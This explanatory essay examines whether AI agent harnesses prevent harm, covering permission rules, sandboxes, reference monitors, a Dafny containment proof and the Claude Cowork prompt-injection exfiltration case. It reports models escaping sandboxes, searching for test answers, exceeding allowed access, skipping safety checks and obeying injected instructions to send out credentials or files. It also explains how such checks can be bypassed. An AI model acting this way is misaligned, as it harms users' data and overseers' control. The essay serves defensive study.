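# Evidence for the claim that an agent harness prevents harm

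## Agent harnesses and what it means to say one prevents harm

An agent harness is the software that connects an AI model to the rest of a computer system. A large language model by itself takes in text and returns text. The harness sends the model its instructions, reads the replies, runs whatever tools the replies call for (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file), passes the results back, and limits what those tools may do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent, in shorthand, as a model plus a harness, and traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent in the Cursor code editor.

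A harness is attractive for safety because it is conventional software, which engineers know how to specify, inspect and test. Nobody can yet verify how a model will behave in every situation. Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that a harness can therefore give guarantees that hold whatever the model does. But no test or proof can establish that a harness prevents harm in general, because "harm" is too vague for anyone to say what would count against the claim.

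### From the model's output to an outside effect

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests. The harness sends the model one block of text containing the request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, part of which uses a fixed format to name a tool and its arguments. In this case, it names the shell tool and gives the command that starts the tests. This reply is only a request, and the command has not run yet.

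The harness now decides whether to carry out the request, and Anthropic documents the order of its checks. Hooks, which are small programs supplied by the user or an employer, run first and can refuse the call, ask the user about it or let it proceed. Permission rules come next. The harness checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. For example, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud tool will block a harmless listing of stored files, even if another rule allows exactly that listing. If no rule matches, the user sees the command and approves or rejects it, or in the product's auto mode, a classifier model decides instead. The harness enforces these rules, whereas an instruction in the prompt to keep out of a folder affects only what the model tries to do.

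If the user has turned on the sandbox, the approved command starts inside it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from May 2026, Claude Code uses operating system facilities to create the sandbox, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, the command can read most of the computer but write only in the working folder and its subfolders. Its network traffic must go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against a list of approved domains.

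The operating system's kernel produces the outside effect by changing the file or sending the packet. The harness then adds the command's output to the text the model will see next, and the loop starts again. Whatever a test prints or a web page contains becomes part of the model's input, so an attacker who can write there can try to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection.

The request has thus passed through four layers: the model, the harness, the sandbox and the operating system, with the hardware underneath. Authors divide these layers differently. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, count sandboxing as one of the harness's eight components, while Moon and Varshney put the sandbox below the harness. It helps to keep the two apart when judging evidence because, as Gertler and colleagues stress, they fail independently.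 If permissions fail, an agent can delete the user's work inside a sound sandbox, and no approval rule can stop a process that has already broken out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same division for Codex, where the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

The layers also differ in what they cover. Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in reading and editing tools or through a shell command, and the University of Vermont warns its users that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The sandbox confines shell commands and the processes they start, while only the permission rules restrict the built-in file tools. The sandbox and the kernel beneath it can also have flaws. Moon and Varshney point out that operators audit sandboxes and kernels without proving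 them correct, and they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a process gain privileges it should not have had.

### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering account from Anthropic, sorts the risks by source into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful out of malice or carelessness, for instance by having it run a destructive command they don't understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.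 Outside attackers work through tools, files and network connections, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness's code.

Model misbehaviour is easy to underrate because attacks are more dramatic. Microsoft describes four failures of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, that involved no attacker. When its access token expired, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete it. When asked to interpret a screenshot, it had no tool for reading images, so it sent the picture to a free public text-recognition service online. It found a customer's password-like secret in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. It also shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed and the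 situation resembled an earlier one in which the shutdown had been safe.

A control that simply blocks an action works the same way whatever the source of the command. As Microsoft puts it, "a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same command." But the source matters a great deal for any defence that works by judging intent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker in the scenario was an outsider, but the instruction came from the legitimate user, so there was no departure from the user's wishes for a classifier to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking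 the outgoing connection.

### The reference monitor

The idea of gathering such limits into one dependable mechanism predates language models by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share a computer. The main threat it considered was a malicious user who was authorized to use the machine and run programs on it. Keeping outsiders off the machine does nothing to stop such a user. A coding agent poses a similar problem because it has legitimate access, writes and runs its own programs, and nobody can guarantee what it will do.

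Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as read, write or execute. The mechanism that implements the monitor must meet three requirements.

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off.
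- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no basis for certifying that it works in every case.

Anderson used the requirements to criticise the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked memory accesses to keep each user's program inside its own area. This check was not always in force, because programs had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the check suspended. Treating the supervisor itself as the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because the supervisor and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely,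 and penetration teams had repeatedly broken in.

Current harnesses fail in recognisable ways. Microsoft's first design kept the harness on a filesystem that the agent could read, which let the agent rebuild the login procedure. A control stored there is hardly tamper-proof. Microsoft later found that an action blocked through one tool could still be taken through another channel that bypassed the hooks, so the system did not always invoke the check. Anthropic's permission rules for shell commands have a similar gap. A rule matches the text of a command, but the same program can run under a differently written command, so Anthropic tells users that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program." Users who need a firm limit should add the sandbox.

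In their standard 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement that nothing bypass the check "complete mediation". Bartoli, in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, calls it the core of access control today. Moon and Varshney call it "effect exclusivity", meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface that the harness checks. Their guarantee depends on this, because even a perfect check on that interface can't prevent harm through a network connection that the agent opens by another path.

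### Turning "prevents harm" into a testable claim

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, turns a vague promise into one that can be tested. Agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, offer controls that pause a run for human approval, cancel it or end it after a time limit. The names of these controls suggest that nothing sensitive happens while a run is stopped, but no vendor had promised this in a formal specification. Khan wrote the implied promise as four clauses: no action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision; a rejected action never takes effect; no action takes effect twice when a run resumes; and nothing more from a run takes effect once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout. Khan defined an action as taking effect when the tool can no longer call it back, such as when it hands an e-mail over for delivery. Every test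 gives a clear yes or no because Khan used this definition and wrote down the condition for failure beforehand.

None of the six frameworks Khan tested fulfilled the whole promise. Five of them offer approval before an action, but in all five a second action in the same step could go ahead while the run waited for the human's answer, so a rejection might come too late. When Khan had live models drive the unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes retail tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap was still there but had no effect.

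A claim about a whole harness should likewise name the property, the version and configuration of the harness, the threat model, the uses it covers, and the failure rate its maker will tolerate.

The property is a rule about effects, precise enough that a reader can tell from a record of what happened whether the harness broke it. "The agent is safe with files" is too vague, but "no command writes outside the working folder" is precise enough if it has also been decided what counts as the working folder when a link inside it points elsewhere. Anthropic warns in its account of Cowork that a harness will let a write escape the folder if it checks the path before resolving such a link.

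A single setting can remove a harness's protection against harm altogether. In May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox could not start, for example because a Linux package was missing, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands without the sandbox. An administrator had to set an option to make that a hard failure. Some add-ons, which Anthropic calls mods, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Codex starts with network access off, and one flag removes both its sandbox and its approvals. Willison (2026) complains in *How we contain Claude across products* that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

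The claim should also name the model, because results depend on both the model and the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a mobile programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI finding, from one evaluation, that its models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside the permitted scope can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. A safety result from one pairing may be very weak evidence about another. Some agents can now edit their own tools and settings, so Gertler and colleagues want a record of the configuration at the start of a run, each material change, and the state at the end.

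A threat model states who or what might cause the harm, and with what access. Khan assumes an honest operator and leaves prompt injection and compromised tools out of scope. That is a reasonable choice, but it matters to a buyer worried about hostile web pages. OpenAI also states a limit of one of Codex's network checks, which looks up a hostname's address before allowing a connection. The check reduces but does not eliminate the risk from an attacker who manipulates the lookup system, so OpenAI advises anyone facing such an attacker to add controls at a lower layer.

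The evidence often covers only some of a product's uses. Claude Code, for example, can also open applications and control the screen. It does this on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox, so evidence about sandboxed shell commands doesn't apply to those actions.

The claim should also state the failure rate it tolerates. When a program checks actions against a fixed rule, zero is a reasonable target, and one confirmed escape refutes the claim. When a defence relies on a model's judgement, the claim should give a rate and the conditions under which it holds. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time when the attacker has a single attempt, and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. The single-attempt figure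 therefore greatly understates the risk from a patient attacker. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, so Anthropic presents it as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

### Boundary properties and properties of meaning

Only some of the properties people want from an agent can go into a claim of this kind. Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if one can state it in terms of the action requested, its arguments, the resulting event at the boundary and the state of the system. They verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, against such a policy, which allows reads only under the workspace folder, calls only to listed tools, and no more than a set number of steps. A program can check each of these rules by comparison,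 without understanding anything the model wrote. Other boundary-enforceable properties concern unauthorised network connections, changes to a database and tampering with monitoring software.

Truthfulness and the absence of deception fall outside the class because checking them requires interpreting what the model's words mean. Good and bad medical advice both pass through the harness as the same permitted action, displaying text. Moon and Varshney leave such properties to methods that work on the model itself, and they say that none of those methods can guarantee them in every case.

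Many wrong actions are ones the agent is permitted to take. The Azure agent was allowed to shut down virtual machines, but it did so on the wrong evidence. Microsoft observes that no policy can identify these cases from the command alone, because the same operation may be routine on a test machine and catastrophic on a critical one. For now, a human must approve every change the agent makes to production systems, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a separate guard to score each action by the operation, its target and the quality of the evidence behind it. Those scores will be judgements that can be wrong, so claims about the guard will need to include an error rate.

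How much a boundary check can accomplish depends on the interface. If the harness offers the model a few specific actions, it can apply a separate rule to each. But if it offers a general-purpose shell, one permitted action ("run this command") covers nearly everything, so a guarantee that the model takes only permitted actions rules out very little.

### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs on the user's computer. In the version Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026, code ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and filesystem. The virtual machine could access the folder the user had chosen and almost nothing else on the host. A proxy restricted outgoing traffic to a short list of approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work.

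Two days after the release, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates that an attacker could still steal a user's files. The attack used a document containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Once the user had supplied the document, the agent followed the instructions and uploaded one of the user's confidential files to that account without asking for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor got the same kind of result with Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injection. Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic describes a real victim. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in an earlier Claude product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows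 Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its first detection to October 2025.

Every part of the network control worked as designed. The proxy let the traffic through because Anthropic's domain was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Of the five parts of a testable claim, the property is the main difference between what the sandbox delivered and what a user would have wanted.

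| Part of the claim | What the sandbox delivered | What the user needed |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Traffic goes only to approved domains | Files reach no account except those the user has chosen |
| Harness | Cowork research preview, January 2026, with Anthropic's interface on the list | The same |
| Threat model | Any code in the virtual machine, whatever prompted it | An attacker who can place text in a document that the agent reads |
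| Uses | Work on a folder that the user has shared | The same |
| Tolerated failures | None | None |

The right-hand column describes what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement in their glossary, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. A list of approved destinations is a good substitute for confinement only if nobody can use one of those destinations to pass data to someone else.

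Anthropic now regards approving a domain as approving every function that anyone can reach through it, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Approving its own interface had meant approving uploads to any Anthropic account. The same reasoning applies to any large service on which strangers can open accounts, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can open a path for data to leave. The places to which a thief would send a stolen credential are often places the agent has to reach, so Microsoft's proxy now ties each credential to one tool call, one destination and one operation, and a credential for one GitHub repository does not work for another.

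The original proxy checked where traffic was going but not whose account it would reach. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that machine. The check has to run there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anderson noted in 1972 that a reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of users and does not supply it. Here a program can identify the account by comparing tokens, so a boundary check can now enforce part of what the user needed. The repair covers only one domain, and every other domain on an allowlist needs the same examination.

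Before January 2026, the narrow claim could have had strong evidence. A proof that traffic went only to approved domains could have been flawless, and millions of automated tests, each counting a connection to an unlisted domain as a failure, could have found no failures. Complete mediation could also have held, since the stolen file did pass through the proxy. Moon and Varshney call this kind of failure a property-completeness gap, meaning that the written policy does not capture the safety that people intended. No amount of further evidence for the same property would have closed that gap.

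### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on claims about a harness, and a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, may draw on all of them. A machine-checked proof, in which a program such as Dafny verifies every step, can cover every action a model might request, but it concerns a mathematical model of the harness and depends on assumptions about the running one. Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures. Differential testing, a related method, looks for disagreements between two implementations. Khan used it to compare a verified model of an approval gate with the deployed code and found no disagreements in 12 million operations. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. Anderson judged that when the "tiger teams" of 1972 found nothing, the security of the system was unknown. Incident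 records, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, show what has gone wrong in actual use, but estimating a failure rate from them also requires knowing how much use there was in which the failure could have occurred.

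## Reading a machine-checked proof of containment

The protection a machine-checked proof gives depends on the exact statement it proves, so anyone who relies on the proof needs to be able to read it. Moon and Varshney's proof in *Containment Verification* is a good one to start with. It is small and, as far as they know, the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

Moon and Varshney verified the dispatch loop of PocketFlow, an open-source Python framework of about 100 lines. The loop runs an agent that a developer has laid out as a graph. Each node does one piece of work, such as reading a file or prompting the model for the next step, and then returns a label. The loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain also have some form of this loop.

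The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and Dafny tries to prove that whenever the first condition holds, the second will hold once the code has run. Dafny is also used heavily in industry. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services spent four years rebuilding in Dafny the authorization engine that it invokes a billion times per second.

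### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

The proof assumes almost nothing about the model. In program verification, to "havoc" a variable is to give it an arbitrary value, so that anything proved afterwards holds for every value. Moon and Varshney do this to the model's output, letting the model return any value of a type called Action at each turn. The proof therefore covers a helpful model, a confused one, one compromised by a prompt injection and one that is trying to escape, since each can only return a value of that type.

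The Action type restricts what the theorem covers. PocketFlow's verified interface has four kinds of action. A read request can carry any path, but a request of a fifth kind is not an Action, so the theorem does not cover it.

A model produces text, which a parser must turn into an Action for the verified loop. The proof doesn't cover the parser, but the loop checks each action after parsing. If the parser misreads a reply, the agent may take a wrong action that the policy permits, but the loop will still block a forbidden one. The proof assumes only that the parser returns a value of the right type and has no outside effects of its own.

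### States, events and the policy

The proof describes the dispatch loop as a state machine. Its state contains three fixed settings (the workspace folder, the list of allowed tools and the maximum number of steps) and a running record of the paths read, the tools called and the steps taken. Each transition takes the current state and one action, and yields a new state and a boundary event. A boundary event represents an effect outside the loop, such as reading a file. When the loop refuses an action, the event is a "stutter", which represents no effect.

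The boundary policy is a predicate, or true-or-false test, on the event at every step. It allows a read only if the path is under the workspace root, a tool call only if the tool is on the allowlist, and a further step only while the loop is within its limit.

Suppose the workspace root is `/work/`, the only allowed tool is search, and the agent has used three of its ten steps. The model could now request either of two files.

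| | Permitted request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Action from the model | Read `/work/notes.txt` | Read `/home/ana/passwords.txt` |
| Is it a value of the Action type? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the path start with `/work/`? | Yes | No |
| Is there a step left? | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary event | A read of that file | A stutter |
| Recorded reads afterwards | One more path | No change |

The model can make both requests. The policy restricts events, so it requires only that the loop never perform the forbidden read.

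The example also shows that the rule must be read literally. The published theorem requires that each recorded path *starts with* the workspace root. If this is a plain text comparison, as the name suggests, a path that begins with `/work/` and later moves up out of that folder will satisfy the rule even though the file is outside the workspace. Other code would have to resolve the path before the comparison, and a reader should find out where that happens. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) prove a stricter rule for their own harness, under which a file tool cannot name a path that leads outside its permitted folders.

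### Refinement: a simple machine and a detailed one

A real dispatch loop has a graph, a history and other details to track, so it is hard to see at a glance that it obeys its policy. Moon and Varshney therefore describe two machines. The abstract machine is little more than the policy written as a set of allowed moves, so its safety is easy to prove. The operational machine follows the dispatch loop in detail. Moon and Varshney prove that the operational machine never does anything the abstract one could not do, a relationship known as refinement.

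Comparing the machines requires translating operational states and events into abstract ones. Let α(s) be the abstract version of an operational state s, with the extra detail removed, and β(e) the abstract version of an event e. Refinement then consists of three conditions.

1. **Start.** If s is a possible starting state of the operational machine, α(s) is a possible starting state of the abstract one.
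2. **Step.** If the operational machine can go from s to s′ on some action, with event e, then the abstract machine can go from α(s) to α(s′) on the same action, with event β(e).
3. **Policy.** If β(e) satisfies the abstract machine's policy, e satisfies the operational machine's policy.

In a correct loop, the request for the password file leads to a stutter. The abstract machine can stutter too, so the machines still match. If a programming mistake lets the read through, the event e is a read of `/home/ana/passwords.txt`. The abstract machine has no move that produces this event, so the Step condition is false and Dafny rejects the proof.

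The Policy condition guards against a bad translation. Suppose β translated every read as "some file in the workspace", whatever the actual path. The abstract machine would always look safe, whichever files the loop had opened. This β would fail the Policy condition, because a permitted abstract event could correspond to a forbidden real one.

The Step condition may fail for states that can never occur, such as one where the step counter is at three but the history has seven entries. The proof excludes such states with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. PocketFlow's invariant requires, among other things, that the history be as long as the step count and that the count stay within its limit. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hardest part of a proof like this one, but a reader does not need to follow that part, because Dafny rejects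 any invariant that is false at the start or that some step breaks.

Refinement requires everything the operational machine does to have an abstract counterpart, but it doesn't require the operational machine to do everything the abstract one could. A loop that refused every request would therefore pass, so the proof provides no evidence that the agent is useful. A buyer would have to test the agent to find that out.

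### The soundness theorem and its proof

By the soundness theorem, if the three conditions hold and the abstract machine obeys its policy on every sequence of actions, then every event in every run of the operational machine obeys the boundary policy, whatever the model returns.

The proof is by induction on the length of the run. The two machines match at the start by the Start condition. Suppose they still match after n steps, and the model then returns any action. When the operational machine moves on that action, the abstract machine can make a corresponding move on the same action by the Step condition, so the machines match again after n + 1 steps. Every run of the operational machine, however long, therefore has a matching run on the abstract machine with the same sequence of actions.

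A second induction shows that the shadow run is safe, because the abstract machine starts in a safe state and none of its moves leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The Policy condition then transfers this result, event by event, to the operational machine, and the proof holds however the model chose its actions.

The final Dafny statement implies that, in every state of every valid run, each recorded read path starts with the workspace root, each recorded tool call is on the allowlist, and the step count is at most the maximum. These properties hold because the loop adds only permitted events to the record. The statement does not restrict reads that are never recorded.

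### From the state machine to the running program

The theorem that Dafny checked is about a state machine written in Dafny. To apply it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney add a corollary that also assumes effect exclusivity, their name for complete mediation, which means that the agent can cause outside effects only through the compiled, verified loop. If that assumption holds, every outside effect the agent causes obeys the policy. Nobody has proved the assumption, and Moon and Varshney list what could make it false: direct Python calls, open access to files or the network, runtime bugs, kernel flaws and hardware faults.

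The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold of the real system but is not itself proved. For PocketFlow, it contains the policy, the translations α and β, effect exclusivity, the code that delivers actions to the loop, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. Some of this is handwritten, because Dafny compiles the verified program into Python but, according to its reference manual, programmers must write the connections to outside code themselves. *Testing Dafny Experience Paper* explains that proving tools like the verifier and compiler correct would take too much effort, and describes a framework for testing them instead.

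The operational machine also leaves out concurrency, timing and side channels (indirect information leaks, such as through how long an operation takes). Moon and Varshney compare this to the exclusion of hardware faults from the proof of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. The comparison is fair, but concurrency seems a bigger omission for a harness than hardware faults are for a kernel. In Khan's tests of approval controls, for example, a second action took effect while the first waited for a human.

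Other recent proofs about agents have the same limit. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what the proof checker Lean has verified from the explicit assumptions needed to apply those results to a deployed system. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves integrity properties of an agent's stored memory, notes that Lean certifies the formal statements, not that a running harness matches them. The verified core of *Agenra* (2026) authorizes an agent's tool calls. The monitor checks that a human approval exists and uses it up, but the quality of the human's judgment has to be taken on trust.

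### What a shell does to the guarantee

PocketFlow's example policy does not mention a general-purpose shell, which most coding agents have. Suppose a developer adds one to the allowlist, and the model calls it with a command that prints `/home/ana/passwords.txt`. This produces a tool-call event. For these events, the policy checks only whether the tool's name is on the allowlist, so it permits the call. The operating system opens the file, and the model receives the contents.

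The shell did the reading instead of the loop's own read action, so no read event has occurred, and every path in the record still starts with `/work/`. Dafny still accepts the proof and the theorem is still true, but it no longer keeps the model away from the password file. Moon and Varshney write that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the harness's safety is then limited by what the shell can do.

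A stricter policy could inspect the command, but no checker can determine in advance, for every program, which files it will open. The developer could also put the shell in a sandbox that hides the password file. That may work well, but the protection would then come from the sandbox, which this proof does not cover.

The remaining option is to leave the shell out and offer a few narrow actions. Moon and Varshney recommend narrow interfaces for this reason, but removing the shell can make an agent much less capable. On 37 command-line tasks, Eisenach and colleagues found that the share solved within three attempts fell from 41.7% to 27.0% when they removed the shell from their harness. They had not tuned the harness, so tuning may narrow the gap. For now, a vendor advertising both a full shell and a proof of containment should explain what the proof guarantees about commands run in the shell.

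### The evaluation

Claude models wrote much of the PocketFlow specification and proof. Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code of a workflow, Claude Opus 4.7 writes the formal description and the proof, and Dafny checks the result. If the proof fails, the model may revise the proof file but not the main theorem.

A model that writes both the safety property and its proof might write a property that just describes what the code already does. Faulty code would then satisfy it as easily as correct code. To prevent this, the step that writes the property receives the interface and a trusted template, but not the implementation. Later steps in the pipeline see the code but cannot weaken the property.

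Before the final proof attempt, the specification must pass three checks.

- **Resolution.** The Dafny files must parse and have consistent types, within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline cuts the invariant down to a bare minimum and empties the supporting proofs. Dafny must now reject the result. If it still accepts, the specification demanded nothing that took any proving.
- **Discrimination.** A model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject that version too.

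The mutation checks draw on IronSpec, a framework for testing formal specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect implementation pass verification. It also describes an earlier case involving IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once. The implementation ensured this, but when researchers disabled the code responsible, Dafny still accepted the system.

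Moon and Varshney tested their pipeline on two workflows, an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, in four runs with and without the information barrier. Every dispatch path passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. The runs without the barrier used 25–56% more because the model also had to read the code. In a separate test suite, the compiled Python program received a mix of permitted and forbidden actions and recorded only permitted events.

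Verification times are short enough that a sceptical buyer could rerun such a proof after every change to the harness. The evidence that the method extends to other harnesses is much weaker. Both workflows run on the same tiny framework with four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney regard interfaces with dozens of kinds as the real engineering test. The perfect pass rate on the three checks is also less reassuring because they passed a specification they should have rejected.

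### A condition with nothing to constrain

The defective specification came from the document-retrieval workflow, where the sensitive operation is fetching a document. The safety rule should be that the agent fetches only documents on an approved list. The trusted template had a record of tool calls and a list of allowed tools, but no field for documents.

Because of the barrier, the model had no access to the code and had to use the template. It treated each document fetch as a tool call and the list of allowed tools as the list of approved documents. The names were misleading, but the resulting condition did constrain the documents.

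Without the barrier, the model identified documents and tools as separate fields in the code. It left the template's record of tool calls unchanged at every step, on the grounds that this workflow had no such calls to check. The theorem's second condition, that every recorded tool call is on the allowlist, was then true only because the record was always empty. No condition applied to fetching documents, which was the one thing worth restricting.

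Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Dafny correctly accepted it, since a statement about every member of an empty list has no counterexample. The three checks missed the problem because they tamper with the invariant and the proof, which also contained substantive claims about the step count and the history. Dafny rejected the proof when those claims were damaged, as the checks required. None of the checks tested whether each safety condition ever applied to anything.

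Moon and Varshney call this failure silent abstention and propose also checking that the record behind each condition is non-empty in at least one reachable state. This would have caught the missing documents. It would not catch a workflow that records only some of its fetches, because one entry is enough to pass. A reader can learn more by asking, for each condition in a theorem, to see a realistic request that the harness refuses because of that condition. The document workflow without the barrier would have failed this test, because the tool-call condition would not have blocked any fetch.

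Conditions of this kind are common in agent software. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) looked for checks that pass when the thing they should examine is missing. They found 47 in their own catalogue of agent loops, in code that had shipped and passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known citations, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that was not on the list. These checks are ordinary programs, not theorems, but they have the same flaw.

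Evidence on Dafny specifications in general supports the same conclusion. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve small programming problems using an existing method that goes through Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those it accepted contained no statement of what the result should be. The example in the prompt contained none either, so this reflects the method more than the model. Still, it shows that a program can be called "verified" when nothing specifies what its result should be.

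Silva and colleagues applied a stricter standard, under which a specification is strong only if it allows exactly one output for each valid input. They certified 3,910 specifications and found 3,323 of them weak, including many that the benchmarks had labelled strong. One weak specification, for a program that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always answers zero would pass. The one-output standard suits a calculation but not a containment policy, which is supposed to let the model choose among many permitted actions. A containment policy should be judged by whether it excludes the harmful ones.

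### Empirical, distributional and universal guarantees

Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by the cases they cover. An empirical guarantee is based on the cases someone has tried, as in a benchmark or red-team exercise. A distributional guarantee is a statistical bound on how often a model will misbehave on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A universal guarantee holds for every case. Moon and Varshney classify their own theorem as universal because it holds for every value of Action.

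The ranking makes sense when there is an attacker, because attackers choose their own inputs instead of sampling from a statistician's distribution. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 show how much this can matter, with attacks succeeding far more often after 100 adaptive attempts than after one. A universal guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the action. There is also some direct evidence that proof finds what testing misses. Khan applied formal methods to a small approval gate and exposed two defects that tests had not found. One let a late rejection enter the record for an action the gate had already released, so the record listed the action as both released and rejected.

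The ranking orders guarantees by how many cases they cover, not by how much harm they rule out. A universal guarantee about the first few characters of a file path may be less useful to a hospital than a statistical one about dangerous medical advice. Moon and Varshney want a formal method for combining a universal guarantee at the boundary with a distributional one about content, but they do not have one yet. They also want red-teaming in any safety-critical system. Another reason to do it is that a red team attacks the running program, including the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

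### Does the guarantee hold up as models improve?

The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes Moon and Varshney's guarantee as "invariant to model capability" over the modelled action boundary. The paper's current abstract instead describes the guarantee as independent of alignment, but the discussion still argues for the stronger claim. Methods that work on the model depend on facts about it that become harder to check as it becomes more capable. Containment depends on whether a formal specification matches deterministic code, which does not change when the model improves. A more capable model still chooses from the same set of Actions, all of which the theorem covers.

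This is correct as a statement about the theorem, but whether the protection holds up is a separate question. Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed system can fail, and that list is a good way to test the protection.

If the refinement proof fails, Dafny reports the failure before anyone deploys the system, so a more capable model gains little from it, provided the operator runs Dafny on the version that ships. The exception is an agent that can edit its own harness. Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change that breaks a theorem will not build, but the agent can get around this by rewriting the theorem. They recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification. The locked theorem in Moon and Varshney's pipeline serves the same purpose.

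The system can also fail if some outside effect bypasses the modelled events, which Moon and Varshney call an effect-faithfulness gap. Whether an agent finds such a gap depends heavily on the agent. A weak one may leave an unguarded network connection unused for years, while a strong one may find it within minutes, which would fit Anthropic's experience with its more capable models. So the chance of harm from a given gap rises with the agent's capability, even though the software and the theorem stay the same.

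The last possibility is a property-completeness gap, like the one that let files leave Claude Cowork. In the PocketFlow example, an agent could read a confidential file in the workspace and then put its contents into a query to the search tool. The path starts with `/work/`, the tool is on the allowlist and the agent is within its step limit, so both actions are consistent with the theorem. A more capable model is likely to be better at finding harmful combinations of permitted actions, just as it is better at finding useful ones.

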